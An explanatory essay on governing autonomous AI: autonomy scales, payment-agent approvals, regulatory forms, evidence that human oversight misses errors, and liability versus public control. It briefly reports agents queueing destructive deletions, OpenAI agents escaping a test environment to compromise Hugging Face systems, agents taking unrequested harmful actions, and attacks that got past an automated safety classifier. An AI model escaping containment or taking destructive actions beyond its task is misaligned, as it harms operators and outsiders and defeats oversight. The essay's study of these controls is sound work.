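# Who should set and enforce limits on autonomous AI systems: public bodies or private companies?

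## What is autonomy in a deployed AI system, and who can limit it?

An autonomous AI system carries out a task, such as driving a car, sorting benefit claims or buying a plane ticket, without a person approving or directing each step. Companies, hospitals, government agencies and armed forces now use such systems. Many of these uses are high-stakes deployments, meaning that an error can lead to the loss of life, health, liberty, livelihood or public security. The company that builds a system is its developer, and the company or agency that puts it to use is its deployer (one firm can be both). Developers, deployers, lawmakers, regulators and courts can all restrict what a system does on its own, and people disagree about who should have the final say.

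For example, on 13 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, launched an online payment tool for its AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number that keeps the real one hidden from the agent. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods. A Visa executive quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* imagined an agent asking "Do you want me to just not check?" after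 the user had approved a thousand purchases.

A system can gain autonomy without any change to its model. Software that now waits for a fingerprint before making a purchase could spend, say, $500 a month unattended after somebody changes a setting.

### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or directing each step. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Autonomy and capability are easy to confuse because the systems people trust to work alone tend to be the capable ones. But a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent with only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody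 checks its results.

The calculator case also involves what Feng and colleagues call agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can reach. Whether an action can be undone is a separate question. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a fact about the action, regardless of who authorises it. For example, a nonrefundable ticket is nonrefundable whether or not a person approved the purchase.

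Feng and colleagues describe levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed, they imagine asking one agent, with the same model and tools, five times to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1, the user is an *operator* who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent does the planning and the work, and asks the user for advice. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no way to take over the work.

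A level 4 user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and returns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are closed test environments and tasks so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

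Products rarely have a single level of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) placed 30 deployed agents on this scale from public documents and demonstrations, without running tests. A single chat product could be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and between levels 3 and 5 in its "deep research" mode. ChatGPT Agent, at levels 2 to 4, asked for approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, ranked at levels 4 to 5 and worked without such approvals once a user had started it. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, ranked at levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing an agent and at level 5 once the agent ran on automatic triggers.

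### What a system can do and what it may do

Feng's scale describes how a person and an agent interact. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two scales they built at ExxonMobil for a slightly different problem, deciding whether a company should switch an agent on. One scale, C1 to C5, rates what a system can technically do. The other, A1 to A5, sets what the company allows. The allowed levels are informally called "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it can act if a person approves the action, the action is reversible, or there is another safeguard against harm. At A4 people set goals and constraints beforehand and stop approving individual steps. At A5 they write the policies and leave the agent to operate within them.

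In this scheme, a system's capability sets only the maximum autonomy it may be given. The company holds two working systems one level below that maximum. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 but runs at A3, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers with the roughly 20,000 field reports they review each year. It is rated C3 but may only advise, because wrongly sized equipment cannot be taken back once it is down a well. This is the company's own account, but it does show that a business can find reasons to use less autonomy than it has available.

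The same number can mean different things on these scales. A shopping agent that works alone but needs approval for each purchase would be at level 4 on Feng's scale and A3 on Zheng's. It would be at A2 on the scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which starts at A0. It would be on the second step, "human-in-the-loop", of the OECD's four-step scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). A rule that capped agents at "level 3" would therefore forbid this agent on Feng's scale and permit it on Zheng's.

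Any such rating also assumes that the person approving the agent's actions reviews them first. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves everything without review, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states.

### Where a limit can go

The earliest chance to limit autonomy is during training, when a developer can teach a model to refuse certain tasks or to stop and ask before certain actions. That behaviour tends to carry over to every product built on the model. But the model has to recognise when the limit applies, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may have trouble working out which actions those are.

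Product designers can limit an agent's autonomy. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends, among other controls, a preview of the plan, a confirmation before any irreversible or ambiguous step, and a way to pause the agent or take over from it. Designers can also place limits outside the model. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a set of technical rules for payment firms, calls for credentials that work only for the purchase the user approved. This limit holds even if the model misunderstands the request. However, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that ran autonomously had none.

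The deployer then decides which accounts, tools and data the agent can reach, and which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but its business customers can configure that requirement, and agents on automatic triggers can work without approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility similarly, with developers building the means of oversight and deployers choosing which to use based on each action's risk and reversibility. It would also let deployers relax approvals as an agent proves reliable. With a consumer product, much of this falls to the user, who may set a spending cap from a phone.

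The split can leave gaps. According to the *Index*, when a business builds an agent on someone else's platform, neither side can fully see or control what the other contributes.

A developer can also set limits by contract, through a usage policy that forbids certain uses of its system, including ones the system is capable of. These terms bind only those who accept them, and the developer can't act on a breach until it notices one. Companies that agents try to do business with can also refuse to deal with them. Constantin reports that United Airlines plans to block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform.

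Unlike all of these, law can bind people who never agreed to it. A statute, a regulator's order or a court's injunction can prohibit a use outright. Law can also work through the other points, for example by requiring a stop button in the product or a human decision in the deployer's procedure.

### Setting, checking, enforcing and paying

Regulating AI involves several jobs. Scott's *Organizational Variety in Regulatory Governance*, a comparison of regulators in developed countries, divides control into setting a standard, detecting departures from it, and correcting them. Many regulators do only one or two of these jobs. In most of the countries Scott discusses, ministries and legislatures keep the power to make rules, and courts keep the power to impose formal penalties. The advertising industry's self-regulatory bodies are unusual in doing all three jobs. When Scott wrote, Britain's Advertising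 Standards Authority drew its powers from a contract among its members rather than from statute.

A fourth job is compensating people who are hurt when a limit fails. It needs separate treatment because the body that wrote the rule or certified that the product met it may owe them nothing.

The common forms of regulation hand out these jobs in different ways:

- In self-regulation, companies write the rules and check their own compliance.
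- In co-regulation, companies or private bodies do part of the rule-making or checking under a public authority that has power to intervene. Cullen International's *New benchmark on co regulatory systems for the protection of minors* (2019) draws the line at the state's role: absent from self-regulation, but present in co-regulation as the source of the mandate, as the enforcer of last resort, or as both.
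- In self-certification, a maker declares that its product meets public standards, and the regulator acts afterwards if it does not. New cars in the United States reach the market this way.
- Pre-market approval reverses the order. A regulator must agree before anyone may sell or use the product, as with the riskiest medical devices in the United States.
- In delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff carry out part of the official safety review. American aircraft makers work under such an arrangement.

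Forms of regulation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, which sets European Union rules for broadcasters and video services, encourages both self-regulation and co-regulation, but requires the industry codes to include independent monitoring and effective sanctions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, codes of conduct are formally voluntary. But they are part of a binding legal framework, and the think tank interface notes that they can have legal consequences in practice.

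A single system can also have more than one regulator. The table compares an approved purchase through ChatGPT Wallet with ExxonMobil's data-repair agent, for which one company does every job.

| Job | Purchase through ChatGPT Wallet | ExxonMobil's data-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limit | OpenAI requires approval for each purchase | The company's AI governance process allows A3 |
| Checking it | The user reviews the items, total and card | A human supervisor monitors the results |
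| Enforcing it | The card network issues a token only after approval | The company's supervisor and software controls block or reverse actions |
| Paying when it fails | The merchant or card issuer, in disputes that card rules cover; otherwise unsettled | The company, for damage to its own data |

Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is unsettled, and this matters more as people approve fewer of its actions. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and the merchants delivered what the agent ordered, so there is no fraud or defective product to complain about. Better records would only partly help. Google's Agent Payments Protocol links a user's request to the final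 transaction through signed records, which can cover purchases made later without the user present, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts new ChatGPT buy button and open source agentic commerce*. The signatures prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood what the user wanted.

The loss could fall on the user, the model's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment firm, and Wagman finds no rule that determines which. One proposal is to assign the loss in advance to whichever party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made parties that had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will agree on such a rule by themselves, since each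 would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

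## Does human oversight make an autonomous system safe?

Most of the limits described so far depend on a person who can step in, such as the shopper who approves a purchase or the supervisor who watches a data-repair agent. Human oversight is that person's power to approve, monitor, override or stop a system. Companies and governments rely on it heavily, but researchers have tested how well people do the job, and the results are mostly discouraging.

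### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. The requirements, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, are mainly about design. The provider, roughly the developer, must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting.

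The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The provider must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

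Article 14 also does not specify how many errors an overseer has to catch, and its duties are not yet in force. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices.

### How well people review machines

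When the AI Act was still a draft, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty of these restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Fourteen stressed officials' freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

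Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. London police judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode the algorithm, but typically to detain defendants whose release it had recommended. Oversight worked better in at least one place, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green also argued that oversight policies cause harm by making dubious algorithms look safe and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame onto low-level staff.

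*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, tended to show gains, but there were too few studies of them to rule out chance.

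In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and code the studies. The update covers generative AI and shows the same pattern, although almost none of its studies overlap with the earlier set. The table gives differences in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
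|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (from the 171 results that tested AI alone) |

Whether adding a person to an AI system improves its results depends a lot on which of them is better at the task. In one experiment from the 2024 analysis, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When the same set-up was used with photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore the AI. This is a problem for oversight because organisations have the most reason to hand work to an AI when it outperforms their staff.

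These are averages, though. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if that person reliably stops the rare disaster.

### Whether reviewers catch the serious errors

Experiments that plant errors test this more directly. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

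People can also miss a problem because an automated system fails to flag it. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers assessed cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

Warning people about automation bias, as Article 14 envisages, may not be enough. In another trial from the same review, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, but those given advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

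Reviewing software agents is harder because they can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and swapped one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. A separate automated classifier that judges each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

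Anthropic was testing its own product, and it cited the results when it made the automated check the default. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. Even so, the gap is very large, and a human reviewer would have added little to the classifier. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

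Many users have stopped approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening.

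### Why review fails

People can miss dangerous commands when they have many requests to review. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. People can also be too slow. In a session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have wrecked hundreds of processors' worth of training jobs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas someone reading an activity log might have learned of them only afterwards.

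Some outputs are also much harder to check than others. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores on difficult cases (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a flagged spot on a scan quickly, while checking a fluently written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but it fits both results.

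Other failures are invisible to any single reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could not have noticed either problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

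A reviewer can also have responsibility without real power. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Yet the doctor usually didn't choose the model or its alert threshold. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers a right to override, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for countering automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

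### Whether overseers lose their skills

A reviewer must stay good at a task to catch a machine's mistakes, and relying on the machine may erode that skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the most discussed evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

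Zhou urges caution because the patients in the before and after groups differed in some respects, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software and showed no clear change once it was gone.

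The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some other procedures when the researchers measured them, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. That is reassuring for a hospital that stops using the software, but less reassuring for human oversight, because an overseer, like the Polish doctors, works with the machine every day.

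### The case against fully autonomous agents

If review is this weak, one response is to build systems that leave people more control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper ranks systems by how much the model controls the course of a program. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses tools, and then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

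Each step up this ladder takes control away from people and lets errors spread further. A model that gets a fact wrong in a chat may mislead one reader. In an agent, the same mistake can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and later steps then build on the result. An agent free to write and run any code could also override the controls that people rely on to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, such as saving users effort, but think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. They base this view on a review of products and earlier research, which gives reasons to expect more risk at each level but does not measure the increase.

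The opposing view is that control belongs mostly in design, testing and automatic safeguards. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro argues that last-minute human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and subject to the same biases the system was meant to correct. Santoro imagines a dispatch system that sends police disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. Officers could override it call by call, but the fault lies in the training data and the chosen measure of risk, and should be fixed there. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), Anthropic advises policymakers to focus on monitoring after release and the ability to intervene, and to avoid rigid controls.

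Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that advice, but it also has some supporting data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work.

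Safeguards also fail. Even after improvements, the automated check missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Designers also can't guard against failures that nobody has imagined, which is presumably why Santoro still wants managers to monitor results.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An agent that works all night in a sealed test environment, with a spending cap and an automatic stop, needs no approvals but stays within predefined constraints, so Mitchell's definition wouldn't rule it out. Actions that are both grave and irreversible are harder to deal with, because a stop button can't undo them, so a person or a system has to catch the error beforehand.

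### What makes oversight effective

People seem to review more carefully when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Many of those rejections were probably about taste, but they suggest that people were reading the plans. Automatic checks can handle routine actions and alert a person when something looks unusual. Claude Code, for example, goes back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

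Giving the person a separate part of the job may also help. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different subtasks, although the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Sánchez makes a similar but untested proposal that doctors settle on a possible diagnosis before seeing the machine's.

Deployers need to measure whether their oversight works, whatever form it takes. Counting overrides is not enough, because a rate near zero could mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its output. Sánchez suggests also testing staff periodically without the AI. Green would go further and bar a government agency from using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it has published evidence that its form of oversight works and has won public approval. Such evidence could come from a test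 like Anthropic's planted commands. A hospital or benefits office could slip known errors into its reviewers' queue, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them, and count how many the reviewers catch.

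## Why would companies and public bodies choose different limits?

Human reviewers miss many serious errors, so it matters a lot how much autonomy a system has. A company and a regulator could agree on every fact about a system and still want it to have different levels of autonomy, because they stand to gain and lose different things.

### A simple model

Let a be a system's autonomy, from 0 (a person approves every step) to 1 (nobody approves any step). Suppose that autonomy brings society a benefit of 100a and an expected harm of 100a², both in millions of dollars a year. Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The benefit grows steadily because each skipped approval saves about the same amount of time. The harm grows slowly at first and then faster, because a sensible deployer automates the safest steps first.

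Society's net gain is 100a − 100a², which is largest where a little more autonomy would add as much harm as benefit. The benefit rises at a constant rate of 100 and the harm at a rate of 200a, so the best level of autonomy is a = 0.5. At that level, the benefit is 50, the harm is 25 and the net gain is 25.

Now suppose a company makes the choice. It collects the whole benefit but bears only half of the harm, and outsiders, such as pedestrians in the path of a driverless car, bear the rest. The company therefore maximises 100a − 50a². Its share of the harm rises at a rate of 100a, which doesn't reach the benefit's rate of 100 until a = 1, so it chooses full autonomy. The total benefit and the total harm are then both 100, so society's net gain is zero. Compared with a = 0.5, the company is 12.5 better off and outsiders are 37.5 worse off.

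A public agency can err in the other direction, because people blame officials for accidents they permitted but rarely complain about useful products that never appeared. Suppose an agency counts all of the harm but only 40% of the benefit. It maximises 40a − 100a² and chooses a = 0.2, which gives society a net gain of 16.

| Who chooses | What they maximise | Autonomy | Benefit | Harm | Society's net gain |
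|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 100a − 100a² | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Company that bears half the harm | 100a − 50a² | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Agency that counts 40% of the benefit | 40a − 100a² | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The agency does better than the company only because of the illustrative numbers used here. A company that bore 80% of the harm would choose 0.625, for a net gain of about 23. An agency that counted only 10% of the benefit would choose 0.05, for a net gain of less than 5. Two distortions can also cancel out. Customers usually get some of the benefit from a product, and a company that collected half the benefit and bore half the harm would choose exactly 0.5.

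ExxonMobil may have given its agents less autonomy than they were capable of partly because it would bear much of the loss from their mistakes. A firm that sells claims-sorting software to a benefits office has less reason to be careful, because the people who wrongly lose their benefits are not its customers.

The model measures a death and a lost parcel on the same scale. It leaves out who suffers the harm, whether anyone can undo it, the costs of enforcement, and any way to learn from experience. It also assumes that everybody knows the harm curve, which nobody does for a new system. An agency that weighed benefit and harm properly but believed the harm to be 250a² would also choose 0.2. A company that expected to pay for all of the harm but believed it to be 50a² would choose 1. So an outsider who sees a bad limit can't tell whether the cause is bad incentives or bad information, and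 the two have different remedies.

### Shavell's four tests

A government could correct the company's choice in this model by forbidding autonomy above 0.5. Or it could make the company pay for all the harm it causes, an approach called liability, and the company would then choose 0.5 itself. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

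Companies tend to understand their own products better than officials do, which is usually a reason to favour liability and leave the decision about limits to the company. An AI developer has the model, its internal test results and the logs from millions of sessions. But this advantage is smaller than it looks. Hundreds of hospitals used the sepsis model described earlier before outside researchers showed that it missed two-thirds of cases. For frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no institution, public or private, has carried out evaluations at scale. Leaving the decision to companies has less benefit when they also lack the relevant knowledge.

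Liability also works badly when the responsible party can't pay. Suppose a startup's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the startup is worth $50 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $500,000 a year, or 0.5% of the expected harm. It also has little reason to buy insurance against the rest, since the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. The largest developers could pay for most accidents, but probably not for every disaster that people worry about.

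A company may also avoid paying for harm because nobody sues. Someone whose benefit claim is wrongly rejected may never learn that software was involved, and small losses rarely justify hiring a lawyer. Harm is also harder to trace to one company when one firm supplied the model, another the agent and a third the data. Developers disclosed several containment failures in summer 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In one that July, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) warns that the Act's reporting duty has important limitations and that similar incidents could go unreported.

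Administrative costs, however, favour liability, because courts spend nothing on harmless products, while a regulator that reviews products in advance has to examine those too. A regulator could afford to review a few fleets of driverless cars or a dozen frontier models, but reviewing every shopping agent before release would be far too expensive.

The tests therefore give different answers for different systems. They favour liability for an agent that pays a large company's invoices, because the customer would notice a loss, know whom to sue and be able to afford it. They favour regulation for a system that could shut down a power grid, and also for one that denies small payments to thousands of people who will never go to court. Many systems fall in between. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both is generally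 best, since regulators don't know enough to set the right rule and the chance of escaping payment weakens liability. A rule can prohibit the worst choices, while the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to do better than the rule requires. (What courts and insurers have actually added in AI cases is a later subject.)

### The case for company control

Even people who want a large public role accept that companies know things officials don't. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman write that most of the people who understand AI best are building and selling it. Much of their knowledge is proprietary, so officials struggle to turn a public demand like "make AI safe" into a workable technical requirement. AI products also change within weeks or months, while regulations can take years.

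Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is one of the better-known advocates of a federal AI regulator. Yet in *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) concedes that legislating during a technological change is risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. At the time, members of Congress had introduced more than 300 AI bills, and state legislators about 1,200.

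Regulating too early can be as harmful as regulating too late. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that rigid rules could stifle AI before people understand its benefits. The same worry applies to the agency in the model, which gives up 9 points of net gain that nobody ever sees. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation whose remarks appear in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, makes a milder argument. Coglianese prefers leashes to guardrails because a dog on a leash can explore in any direction while a person still holds the other end.

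Companies also have direct access to the system. A developer that finds dangerous behaviour can retrain the model, change a default setting or withdraw the product the same day. A regulator normally has to learn of the problem and then order the company to fix it.

The obvious objection is that companies have a conflict of interest. A company's knowledge protects outsiders only if the company has a reason to use it for them, and the company in the model chose full autonomy even though it knew the harm curve perfectly. Hadfield and Freedman see this conflict as built into self-regulation, and point out that a company that breaks its own rules faces little beyond damage to its reputation. They add that voluntary rules can make binding ones less likely by persuading the public that somebody has already dealt with the problem. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (October 2026),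 Wheeler makes a related complaint that an accord between the White House and AI companies left the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Defenders of company control answer that customers discipline careless companies. Huddleston and DeHaven, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, want users to pick the winners in AI, with voluntary frameworks for legitimate safety concerns. That could work well when the user suffers the harm, as when a shopping agent books the wrong flights. It does much less for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car they didn't choose, or for a benefit claimant who can't go to another government for benefits. A later section looks at whether companies have kept their promises.

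### The case for public control

Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, blame the large technology companies' privacy violations and spread of misinformation on business decisions rather than accidents of technology. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they argue that the companies chose to keep the savings and leave society with the harm. Several of those companies are now well placed to dominate AI. Wheeler and Baer want an expert federal agency to set expectations for the companies' behaviour, as governments eventually did for railways and atomic power.

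Competition can push even a well-meaning company to allow too much autonomy. Suppose a company in the model pays for all of the harm but can also attract customers from its rivals by making its product more autonomous, which is worth another 100a to it. It now maximises 200a − 100a² and chooses full autonomy. Society gains nothing when customers switch, because one company's gain is another's loss, so the net gain is zero again. If every company does the same, none of them keeps the extra customers. A rule that applies to every company solves this problem, and a careful company might welcome it. Hadfield and Freedman make this argument for mandatory baselines, which protect a responsible developer from less careful competitors. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also puts competition among AI labs first in its list of problems any regulator would face.

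Another argument concerns consent, and it applies even if companies choose good limits. How much risk to accept in exchange for convenience, and who should bear it, are questions about values, and engineers have no special authority to answer them. Hadfield and Freedman call this the democratic gap. They argue that a company that sets a standard speaks for its shareholders or members, while a government can speak for the public. In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, applies this even to companies with good intentions. Ramos discusses Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and sees the episode as a failure of government, because basic ethical limits should not depend on whether a private firm insists on them.

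Voters have an indirect power over regulators that they don't have over a developer's usage policy. They don't choose an agency's staff and rarely know what it is doing, but a legislature can change the agency's mandate, a court can review its decisions, and voters can replace the government that appointed its leaders.

### How public control can fail

The classic worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In the model, a fully captured agency would count half of the harm, as the company does, and approve full autonomy.

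Regulatory capture can also produce rules that are too strict, if they burden competitors more than the companies that shaped them. When several leading AI companies called in 2026 for regulation of frontier models, TNW's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to handle a demanding certification process, while startups and open-source developers did not.

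Companies can influence a regulator's definitions as well as its rules. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, June 2026) sets out Google's proposal for an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight, which would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. A regulator that looks only for national-security disasters, for example, could do that job honestly and never examine a system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. But industry money would let the organisation pay competitive salaries, and a regulator that can't hire specialists may depend on companies even more.

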